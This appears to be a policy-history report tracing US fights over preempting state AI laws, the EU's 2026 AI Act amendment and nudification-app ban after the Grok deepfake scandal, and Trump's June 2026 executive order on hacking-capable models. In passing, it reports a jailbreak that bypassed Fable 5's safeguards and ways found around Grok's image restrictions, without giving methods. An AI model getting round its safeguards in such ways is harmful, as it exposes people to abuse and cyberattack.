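Obsolete reported that the measure had gone further than many of its supporters expected. A political consultant advising its opponents said it had also gone further than the technology companies expected, and thought the companies had originally wanted only to discourage more states from passing AI laws. Both claims are second-hand, and neither comes from a supporter speaking on the record, but they are believable because many people who knew the Senate had expected the ban to fail the Byrd rule.

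The companies also disagreed about what to request. A lobbyist opposed to the ban told Obsolete that the ban was a "fluke" that came mainly from Andreessen Horowitz, and that larger companies had worried about looking greedy. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) described the ban as the top priority for large companies including Microsoft and Meta. The two accounts are compatible if the large companies joined the campaign once the ban had a real chance of passing. Microsoft had not mentioned preemption in its comments to the White House, but by June a lobbyist for Microsoft and three other large companies was reportedly promoting the ban.

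The ban's supporters had an idea that was nearly a year old and a scheduled bill to attach it to, which is close to what Kingdon recommends. Howlett would call this a spillover window, because they drew AI into a window that had opened for taxes. But they had done little softening up among Republicans who distrusted large technology companies or cared about states' rights. Thierer told the Associated Press that "the animus surrounding Big Tech" had made the difference. Reconciliation let the supporters do without Democratic votes, but it also let a few dissatisfied Republicans defeat them.

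### The defence bill and the executive order

After the vote, the Institute for Law & AI predicted that any moratorium introduced in the near future would need to come with some substantive federal AI policy to have a realistic chance. Congressional Republicans at first tried again without publishing such a policy. In November 2025 they began circulating language to block state AI laws (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). On 20 November they began a late attempt to add it to the annual defence authorisation act, another must-pass bill (Bullock 2025, *AI Federalism*).

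The defence bill did not have to satisfy the Byrd rule, but it needed 60 votes in the Senate, including some from Democrats. Several Republicans also objected, including Blackburn and Hawley in the Senate and Marjorie Taylor Greene, Thomas Massie and Chip Roy in the House. By early December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, was saying the bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption, Reason reported. Congress passed the bill without preemption.

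Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December. The White House had held back a draft in November after Republicans complained. The order told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states with laws it considered onerous. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so California's SB 53 still took effect three weeks later.

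### New drafts in 2026

On 4 June 2026 Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, with four co-authors from both parties. Unlike the 2025 ban, it offered federal rules in exchange for preemption. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but not laws about their use, and the preemption would expire after three years. It would displace California's requirement to publish summaries of training data and part of its law on marking AI-generated content. Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal standards, which state attorneys general could still enforce.

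The draft evidently borrowed from the laws it was meant to replace, including SB 53's revenue threshold and much of its definition of a catastrophe. Some parts were stricter, with penalties of up to $1 million a day and audits of developers twice a year, which SB 53 does not require.

Safety groups opposed the draft anyway. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it turned the current minimum for state AI legislation into a "federal ceiling". His group had already started advertising in Trahan's home state of Massachusetts. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought it offered too little protection to justify preemption. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), House Democrats rejected the draft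 within hours.

Carson's objection is strongest for problems that nobody has foreseen. The draft would have barred states from adding development rules for three years, however quickly models changed, and Congress might well have been slow to add them itself. For risks that California's law already covers, the draft's audits and higher penalties would probably have improved enforcement.

The Senate was working on a separate bill by September. Thune, Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar led the talks. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report that their draft would require developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge that decision in court. In return, the bill would override state AI laws. The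 negotiators had not published a text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

In 2025 Cruz tried to block state AI regulation without offering any federal rules in its place. Fourteen months later he was negotiating a bill that could give the federal government more power over AI models than SB 1047 would have given California. The need for Democratic votes probably explains much of this change, although models had also become more capable, and Cruz said he was concerned about biological and nuclear threats.

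Cantwell, who had helped to defeat the 2025 ban, proposed her own framework. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in October, Londono (2026) argued in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal framework would help consumers and industry only if it overrode state laws.

As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI laws. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and will take control in January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the change in control, but thinks the change could lead to a federal standard. Republicans will no longer be able to use reconciliation as they tried to in 2025, because it is useful only to a party that controls both chambers. Any preemption law in the next two years will therefore need support from both parties.

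| | |
|---|---|
| Opened | 11 May 2025 (House committee's text) |
| Closed | 1 July 2025 (Senate vote), after 51 days |
| Lead times, supporters | Text: over eleven months for Thierer's proposal, none for the broadband condition; people: over two years for Thierer; relationship: at least 38 days with the House committee |
| Lead times, opponents | Text: none; people: years for Blackburn and child-safety groups; relationships: about 20 years between Van Beek and Thune, unknown between Davis and Trump |
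| Reaction times | Cruz: 25 days (broadband condition); Blackburn, Hawley and Paul: at most 46 days (letter to Thune); critics of the compromise: about one day |
| Who changed the result | Blackburn: the removal of the ban (strong evidence). Child-safety and artists' groups: her withdrawal from the compromise (moderate evidence). Governors and attorneys general: Republican opposition (moderate evidence). Davis and Bannon: pressure on Republican senators (moderate evidence), Trump's neutrality (weak evidence, Davis's own account) |
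| What survives today | The states' power to regulate AI; federal preemption exists only in drafts |

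## The 2026 amendment of the EU AI Act and its ban on "nudification" apps

While Congress was debating state AI laws, the EU was amending its AI Act. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's largest set of duties, those for high-risk AI systems, six days before the first of them were due. That deadline had been known for two years. The Omnibus also banned "nudification" apps, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic naked image. The European Commission's proposal for the amendments had not included this ban, which followed a scandal that began more than a month after the proposal.

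### Why the high-risk duties were not ready

The Act's high-risk category covers AI systems for uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and policing, and AI safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. Developers of both kinds must manage risks, check their training data, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for products.

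The Act states the duties in general terms, and companies depend on technical standards to know what counts as compliance. A company that follows an official EU standard can presume it complies with the law. But the European standards bodies were running late, and several governments had not yet set up the authorities to enforce the rules.

Industry had been asking for a delay since 2025. DIGITALEUROPE, the technology industry's trade association, called the delay "a necessary pause" in *AI omnibus* (2026), citing missing standards, guidance and authorities. Governments were also preparing, and Germany submitted a position paper on 23 October 2025, four weeks before the Commission published its proposal on 19 November.

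The Commission wanted to delay the duties until standards and other support were available, but no later than December 2027 or August 2028. The Parliament and the governments replaced this with fixed dates, as Gibson Dunn's *EU AI Act Omnibus Agreement* (2026) explains. Ireland considered fixed dates essential for legal certainty, because companies could not plan around a date that depended on a later decision by the Commission.

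| Duty | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems by use (such as recruitment, education, credit scoring, policing) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products (such as medical devices, toys, lifts) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market by 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
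| National "sandboxes", where companies can test AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

The amendment did not change the duties for general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. The duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system took effect on 2 August 2026, as planned.

### The Grok scandal

In late December 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI added an image-editing feature to Grok, the chatbot on his social network X. Within days, users were making realistic sexual images of real women and girls without their consent. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026) cites an estimate by the Paris nonprofit AI Forensics of at least 6,700 sexual images on 5 and 6 January alone. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, another nonprofit, arrived at a far larger figure, reported by Eunews: 3 million sexually explicit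 images in eleven days, and 20,000 artificial images of child sexual abuse. That is about

3,000,000 ÷ 11 = 270,000 images a day,

or at least forty times the first estimate. The two groups probably counted different things, but even the lower figure describes abuse on a large scale.

xAI first limited the feature to paying subscribers and then blocked such images wherever they were illegal, though AI Forensics found ways around the restrictions. The Commission opened an investigation in January under the Digital Services Act, which governs how platforms handle illegal content. That law covers the spread of such images, while criminal law mostly punishes people after they have made or shared them. In a letter to a member of the Parliament, the Commission acknowledged in March that existing EU law did not ban AI systems capable of producing them.

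The scandal meets even Birkland's strict definition of a focusing event, with women and girls as the community most harmed. Spain named Grok as its reason for proposing a ban, so timing is not the only evidence linking the scandal to the decision.

### How the ban entered both texts

On 15 January, 57 members of the Parliament, from the centre-right to the far left, asked the Commission to ban these apps under the AI Act, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026). The Act requires the Commission to review the list of prohibited practices every year, but the Commission had missed the August 2025 deadline. The Omnibus was a quicker route because legislators were already using it to amend the Act and had to finish before August 2026. In Howlett's terms, a random problem window spilled over into a routine political one.

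Spain and France wrote the first known drafts of the ban. Both come from a Council document dated 11 February and are broadly similar, according to Stieffatre's *France and Spain want to amend AI Act*. They would have banned AI systems "intended" to generate sexual or nude images that violated a person's dignity, sexual integrity or consent. France's draft also covered child sexual abuse material.

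Cyprus, which held the Council presidency, left the ban out of its next compromise text. Spain then marked its proposal "Red line" in its comments, which appear with those of 20 other governments in the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026). Belgium, Ireland and Slovenia supported the aim, but Belgium did not want the ban to delay the Omnibus, Ireland asked for careful drafting and Slovenia warned against duplicating existing law. Finland opposed adding any new prohibition because doing so would push adoption closer to August.

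The presidency added the ban on 10 March, after France, Spain, Germany and Slovakia threatened to block the whole file (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI companies see sexual-deepfakes ban now added to EU countries' position*). The threat was credible because the four countries have about 46% of the EU's population, enough for a blocking minority. Slovakia has only about 1%, but the other three needed a fourth country to form that minority. The Council adopted its position on 13 March.

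The Parliament's co-rapporteurs were Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right European People's Party, and Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal. Their draft, published on 9 February, contained no ban (Digital Watch's *EU split widens over ban on AI nudification apps*). Other political groups then considered amendments. The Greens say that theirs put the ban into the Parliament's text, and their negotiator Kim van Sparrentak said they "had to push hard against Conservatives" (Greens/EFA's *AI 'nudifier ban' will protect women and children in EU* (2026)). On 11 March, the centre-right and centre-left agreed on a package that included the ban, and the full Parliament adopted it on 26 March.

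### What the ban covers

| Text | Material | When a system would be illegal |
|---|---|---|
| Spain and France, 11 February | Sexual content or nudity that violates a person's dignity, sexual integrity or consent | If intended for this purpose |
| Spain, late February | Realistic images, audio or video of identifiable people in intimate, sexual or private situations, without explicit consent | If its aim or effect is a false impression likely to cause significant harm |
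| Parliament, 26 March | Realistic images or videos of an identifiable person's intimate parts or of sexual acts, without consent | Unless effective safety measures are in place |
| Final text, 7 May | Similar to the Parliament's, with audio and a fuller definition of consent; also child sexual abuse material | If intended for this purpose, or if the result is foreseeable and safeguards are inadequate |

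The first drafts would probably not have covered Grok, because xAI had built it as a general chatbot and could have denied any intention to produce such images. The final text, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), closes this gap. It bars developers from putting a system on the market if the system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the banned material without significant technical modification and lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. People and organisations that use an AI system break the ban only if their purpose is to make such material.

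The ban on intimate images does not cover cartoons, imaginary people or edits that do not expose more of a person's body. It also allows medical uses and images made with the person's consent. The ban on child sexual abuse material does not stop authorities from investigating crimes or testers from checking whether a system can be made to break the rules.

The ban was new, but its drafters drew on older law for its main concepts. They took the definition of child sexual abuse material from a 2011 directive and aligned the ban with a 2024 directive on violence against women. Their description of consent as freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous closely follows the EU's data protection law. Spain was also working on a national bill that would make sexual deepfakes a crime.

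### The failed talks and the deal

By the end of March both institutions had the ban in their positions, and the Parliament treated it as a condition of any agreement. The Parliament had to give up little for this, because the governments wanted a ban too. The trilogue session of 28 April collapsed over a different issue, AI in regulated products, after about twelve hours of argument, according to The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps*.

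The Parliament wanted to take products covered by twelve EU safety laws out of the AI Act's direct control and leave them to those laws. Germany's main demand was an exemption for machinery. Spain opposed moving the rules into separate product laws because it thought this would deregulate AI and fragment the EU market.

The negotiators reached a deal early on 7 May after another nine hours of talks. Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules* quotes Kokalari as saying the Council had accepted only the machinery law, after "a major battle". Machinery will still have to meet comparable requirements, which the Commission must write into the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. For the other products, the Commission can limit duties under the AI Act where a product law already gives equal protection.

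The Parliament approved the deal on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later, rather than the usual twenty, because the August deadline was close.

The first known drafts of the ban appeared about six weeks after the end of December 2025, the Council's position after ten weeks and the agreed text after 18. The ban began to apply another 30 weeks later, on 2 December 2026, so companies had more time to adapt to it than legislators had spent writing it.

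### Competing claims of credit

Several people and institutions have claimed or received credit for the ban. La Moncloa's *The European Union agrees to Spain's proposal to ban sexual deepfakes* (2026), a Spanish government announcement, attributes it to Spain. The Greens point to their amendment. Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI 'nudifier' apps takes effect after McNamara-led push* says that McNamara led the push for it.

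Spain and France have the best-supported claim, because their drafts are dated and the presidency gave way after they threatened to block the file. Germany and Slovakia made that threat effective. The Greens' claim fits the order of events in the Parliament, but several groups were considering amendments, and the 57 members who wrote in January came from across the political spectrum. McNamara cannot have originated the ban in the Parliament's text if his draft omitted it. He did help hold a majority together and defend the ban in the trilogue, a smaller but still important role.

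Kokalari was more closely associated with the exemptions for industry, and she won one of the twelve she wanted. Orgalim, which represents European engineering companies, had asked for the same broad change. Finland mentioned Orgalim's proposal in the February comments, so governments knew what it wanted, but Germany's insistence on exempting machinery better explains why that exemption survived. It is also hard to tell how much of the delay was due to industry's influence and how much to the facts it cited, since the standards really were late.

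Women's and children's organisations are much less visible in the record. Spain, the Greens and McNamara presented the ban as protection for women or children, but none publicly credited an organisation representing either group. Such organisations may have had more influence earlier, on the two directives the drafters used.

Digital-rights groups responded differently to the law's two halves. More than forty civil society groups signed a letter against the Omnibus in April. The same month, *Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026) supported the ban on behalf of the Berlin-based group AlgorithmWatch, but asked for a precise definition of consent and no liability for developers whose reasonable precautions someone else had removed. The final text largely does both. This is weak evidence of AlgorithmWatch's influence, however, because the Parliament had already exempted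 developers with effective safeguards, and data protection law offered an obvious model for the definition of consent.

### Whether haste weakened the Act

Critics of the delay argued that "simplification" disguised a loss of protection, particularly in biometric identification and schools. The effects may also last longer than the sixteen-month delay. A company that lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before the new date can generally keep selling it afterwards without meeting the duties, unless it significantly changes the design. The Act already contained this exemption, but the later date lets more systems qualify, so an employer could still be buying an exempt recruitment tool in 2029.

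The main reply is that failing to reach a deal would have been worse. Linklaters' *Omnibus Agreement* (2026) points out that the high-risk duties would then have applied in August without key standards and guidelines. Companies would have had no settled way to show they were complying, and some countries would have had no authority ready to check.

This is a good argument for moving the dates, but not for the rest of the package. Legislators could have passed the delay alone and discussed machinery later. They also softened companies' duty to train their staff in AI, a duty that had applied since February 2025 and was unrelated to the missing standards.

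The negotiations weakened parts of the Act but also kept some safeguards. The Commission had proposed to drop the registration requirement for developers who considered their systems exempt from the high-risk rules, but the final text kept a simplified registration. Legislators also restored the rule that companies may use sensitive personal data to detect bias only where "strictly necessary", as the EU's data protection authorities had recommended in January.

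The successive drafts suggest that four months was enough to fix the ban's most serious flaw, its reliance on a developer's intentions. The law is still unclear about how effective safeguards must be. Its main text requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the banned images, while its introductory explanation accepts safeguards that "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of them. A developer whose filter stops 99% of attempts might meet the second standard but fail the first, and regulators or courts will have to decide which standard applies.

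### The first days of the ban

A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). The week before the ban took effect, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework to enforce it (The Brussels Times, *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect*, 2026).

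That gap matters most for small, specialised apps, which national authorities supervise. The Omnibus gave the Commission's AI Office responsibility for AI systems built into very large platforms, so the office would normally handle a new case involving Grok on X.

| | Delay of high-risk duties | Nudification ban |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | 19 November 2025 (Commission's proposal) | Late December 2025 (Grok's image-editing feature) |
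| Closed | 7 May 2026 (political agreement), after 169 days | 7 May 2026 (political agreement), after about 18 weeks |
| Lead times | Germany's position paper: 27 days; industry's requests: since 2025, exact start unknown; relationships: governments were formal parties to the talks | Text of the ban: none; legal definitions: 14 years for child sexual abuse material; related directive on violence against women: 19 months; relationships: governments and Parliament were formal parties to the talks |
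| Reaction times | Data protection authorities: 62 days; co-rapporteurs: 82 days (draft report); DIGITALEUROPE: 89 days | 57 members of the Parliament: about two weeks; Spain and France: about six weeks (first known drafts); AlgorithmWatch: over three months |
| Who changed the result | Parliament and Council: fixed dates (strong evidence). Germany: the machinery exemption (strong evidence). Industry associations: the delay and the exemption (moderate evidence) | Spain and France, with Germany and Slovakia: the ban in the Council's text (strong evidence). Greens: the ban in the Parliament's text (moderate evidence). McNamara: its defence in the talks (moderate evidence). AlgorithmWatch: the wording (weak evidence) |
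| What survives today | The new dates, with the first high-risk duties due on 2 December 2027 | The whole ban, in application since 2 December 2026 |

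## The United States executive order on AI of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites AI developers to give the government early access to models with advanced hacking abilities. Twelve days earlier, he had cancelled the signing of an almost identical text. The order disclaims any power to license AI models, but ten days after Trump signed it, his administration forced Anthropic to take two models offline.

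### What Mythos Preview could do

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public. Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model, but its skill at programming made it very good at finding security flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it found thousands of serious flaws within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser, nearly all of them without human guidance.

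One flaw had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the problem. The model also combined several flaws in the core of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

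The same ability helps attackers and defenders. Anthropic therefore gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before similar models spread. Anthropic reported in a technical post that over 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched. OpenAI soon had a model, GPT-5.5, that was almost as capable.

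Soon after the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about Mythos. That meeting connects the administration's response to the model, so the window is best dated from 7 April. Mythos fits Birkland's strict definition of a focusing event only loosely. It suggested that greater harm was possible but had not caused any, and the government knew about it before the public did because Anthropic had already been discussing it with US officials. It was also unusual because a company chose when to announce it and how to describe it. Anthropic had a commercial interest in making its model sound powerful, but test results published six days later by Britain's AI Security Institute supported the company's main claim.

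### What the government had ready

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the testing institute that the Commerce Department set up after Biden's order of October 2023, already had access to some models before their release. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI had provided theirs since 2024. On 5 May CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had done more than 40 evaluations. Developers often removed a model's safeguards for these tests, which lets testers measure its full abilities.

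In the same week, Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, and Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, proposed that companies give CAISI any model with substantially new abilities a few weeks before release. Their proposal would not have required a new law.

But CAISI had serious weaknesses. Its experts did not necessarily have the intelligence agencies' cyberattack skills or access to classified information. It also had trouble keeping a director. The White House removed Collin Burns that spring after realising he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)).

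Other agencies were in a worse state. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) describes the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, as "in tatters". The administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, had kept most of its budget but lost its leaders in a political purge in 2025.

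### The draft and the cancelled signing

Officials from several agencies spent weeks negotiating an order. According to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026), they disagreed mainly over who would test the models. Commerce wanted to keep the testing at CAISI, the intelligence agencies wanted to do it themselves, and Bessent was already leading much of the response to Mythos.

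Trump's advisers also disagreed about how far to go. Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, suggested reviewing models the way the Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines. Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, rebuked him publicly, writing that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". Wiles later helped rescue the voluntary order, so she probably objected to licensing rather than to government testing itself.

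Steve Bannon, who had campaigned against the ban on state AI laws in 2025, wanted something stronger. He and more than 60 other Trump supporters signed a letter that week asking the president to test and approve powerful models before release.

On Wednesday 20 May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony the next afternoon. Trump called it off about three hours before the start, when some executives were already flying to Washington. He told reporters he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the country's lead over China.

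David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March, had called the president to object. He argued that companies were already cooperating, that reviews would slow them down, and that a later administration could easily make a voluntary system compulsory. His call surprised officials because he had attended briefings on the order that week and had reportedly indicated he would not oppose it. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes an official describing Sacks as acting "unbeknownst to anybody".

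Accounts differ on who else was involved. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Elon Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. The Jakarta Post's *Who killed Trump's AI order* (2026) includes both this claim, which rests on unnamed sources, and on-the-record denials. Musk wrote that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign, and Meta said the same of Zuckerberg.

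The evidence against Sacks is much stronger, since several outlets reported his call and Trump repeated his argument about China the same morning. According to Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order*, the objections succeeded because they appealed to officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. But Trump may not have needed much persuading. An Axios source said he "just hates regulation", and Politico reported that some chief executives had planned to send deputies to the ceremony, which may have annoyed him.

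### How the order came back

Wiles, Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, revived the proposal. The fullest account is WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, which relies on unnamed officials and others familiar with the talks. Executives at several of the largest AI companies told the administration that it could not put off an order forever because their models would keep getting more powerful. Officials worked through the last weekend of May. On Monday 1 June, Wiles and Bessent attended a meeting at the White House, with Sacks on the phone. Trump concluded that the industry would accept a 30-day review and approved the order that night. Aides finished the text on Tuesday morning, and he signed it that day without a ceremony.

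The large AI companies were therefore on both sides of this contest. OpenAI and Anthropic had supported the May draft, and both welcomed the signed order, as did Google and Microsoft. The opposition came mainly from Sacks and, if the press accounts are right, from the owners of two companies whose models were less capable than the leading ones. A company that expects to release the most capable model has reason to want a predictable review, particularly when officials are already deciding informally who may use it. In the spring, the White House had blocked Anthropic from giving Mythos to more companies.

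### What changed between May and June

The order Trump signed is almost word for word the leaked draft, which Gizmodo published in full in *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*.

| Provision | Draft, May | Signed order, 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| Early access for the government | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Choice of models | NSA director, using a classified benchmark | Same |
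| Participation | Voluntary | Same |
| Disclaimer of licensing | Yes | Same wording |
| Commerce Department | Director of NIST consulted | Secretary of Commerce consulted, through the director of NIST |

The cut from 90 days to 30 is the only change of much practical importance. AI companies release models so often that a 90-day review could delay one model until its successor was nearly ready. It would also have given the testers a longer queue. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute pointed to a recent three-month period in which companies released six models, or two a month. If the government had reviewed every model for the full time, it would on average have had

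2 models a month × 3 months = 6 models

under review at once, compared with two under the 30-day limit. But a shorter review also gives testers less time to understand a model's abilities, and gives everybody else less time to repair the flaws it finds.

### How section 3 works

Most of the order deals with the government's own defences. It gave agencies 30 days to start strengthening federal computer systems, and directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies could coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. It also directed the Justice Department to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

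Section 3 of the order covers the models themselves. It gave officials 60 days to set up two things (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

The first is a classified benchmark, a set of tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director uses it to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Biden's order and the laws in California and Europe rely instead on the amount of computation used in training. A test of ability should catch a small model that is good at hacking and ignore a large one that is not. Ball doubted that officials would manage it, and bet that they were classifying the process to hide their failure to agree on anything better than a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

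The second is a voluntary framework for developers, which has three steps:

- A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on is covered.
- If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
- The developer and the government choose those partners together.

As Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out, the 30 days end when the trusted partners receive the model, and the order does not limit how long they can have it before the public does. The many news reports that described this as a review in the 30 days before public release were therefore not quite right. The order also does not define a trusted partner. It sets no deadline for deciding whether a model is covered, so a developer could wait weeks for an answer before the 30 days began.

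A day before the cancelled signing, Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, had reported that the draft would postpone deciding what to do about a model that officials considered dangerous. The signed order also left this undecided, so under its terms a developer could still release a model after being told it was dangerous.

Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. The administration gave up little by including it, because the order cites no statute that would support compulsory licensing, whereas Biden's reporting duty had relied on the Defense Production Act. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that the same section also creates a government test for dangerous abilities, which a compulsory system would need.

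The work also had no dedicated funding. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the order relied on existing budgets and that the Treasury had not requested funds for the clearinghouse.

### Whether Sacks won or lost

Sacks presented the order as a success. He called the shorter review a "game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases. A source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* also credits Sacks with keeping the framework voluntary and limiting it to advanced models. According to the same report, he and Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council had pushed for the disclaimer.

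Others saw the order as a defeat for Sacks's side. Ball, who opposed the order, called it "a significant loss" for that side and a fairly major win for officials concerned about safety. WIRED described it as a victory for Wiles. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, took a middle position in BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), calling the order "a minor win" for the technology industry and for Sacks, but one that kept many provisions the industry had complained about.

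The drafts partly settle this disagreement. The May text was already voluntary, limited to models with advanced cyber abilities, and included the disclaimer. Sacks may have won those points earlier in the spring, but he cannot have won them by stopping the signing. He failed to prevent an order, and his one gain between 21 May and 2 June was 60 fewer days of government access. His main objection had been that any voluntary review would turn into licensing, and the signed order added nothing to prevent that.

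CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* gives a different reason to doubt that he lost. It argues that the order mostly extended testing the main developers had already agreed to with CAISI, and that technology executives could still hold up White House policy. Its description of the text was right, but events soon overtook its prediction that the order would change little in practice.

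### The export controls of 12 June

On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two new models, Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, which it said was the only way to be sure of complying.

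The administration had already asked Anthropic to hold back the models and failed, according to an official quoted by Axios. Its immediate concern was a jailbreak, apparently reported by Amazon, that could have let anyone bypass Fable's safeguards and use its hacking abilities. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems, perhaps within a few weeks.

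Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* describes the export rules as a way to block the model for everyone, including Americans. The rules were not well suited to this. US law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, but an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog described the rules as a strained fit for access to an AI model. A Biden-era rule would have put model weights on the control list, but Trump's Commerce Department had rescinded it in May 2025.

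The government's dispute with Anthropic made its motives for the export controls harder to judge. In February the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk because it would not drop contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the two sides were still in court. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute had warned on the day of the signing that the NSA director's discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies such as Anthropic (O'Brien (2026), in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). The export controls came from Commerce, not the NSA, and administration allies denied any link with the Pentagon dispute. The reported jailbreak is enough to explain the controls, but officials never published the evidence that would rule out the dispute as a motive.

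The models returned on 1 July, after 19 days and one day before the order's first deadlines for strengthening federal systems. The timing is consistent with the official's explanation, but no public information shows how much the agencies had done by then.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned to release its next model, GPT-5.6, to everyone on 26 June. Instead it first gave access to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this was "at the request of the US government". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release. The delay lasted only 12 days, but a leading developer had waited for official permission to release a model, and the framework meant to govern such reviews did not yet exist.

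Officials were also becoming more secretive about test results. On the day of OpenAI's announcement, Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to the White House about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models.

The framework was due on 1 August. Three days later, officials went through a draft in Washington with companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, according to *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (SiliconANGLE, 2026). *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that only companies taking part would learn the details. Smaller developers objected, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). They had good reason to, since they could not prepare for tests they had not seen, while their largest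 competitors had been able to comment on the draft. Several senators wrote to the administration asking for information about the framework.

### The task force of October

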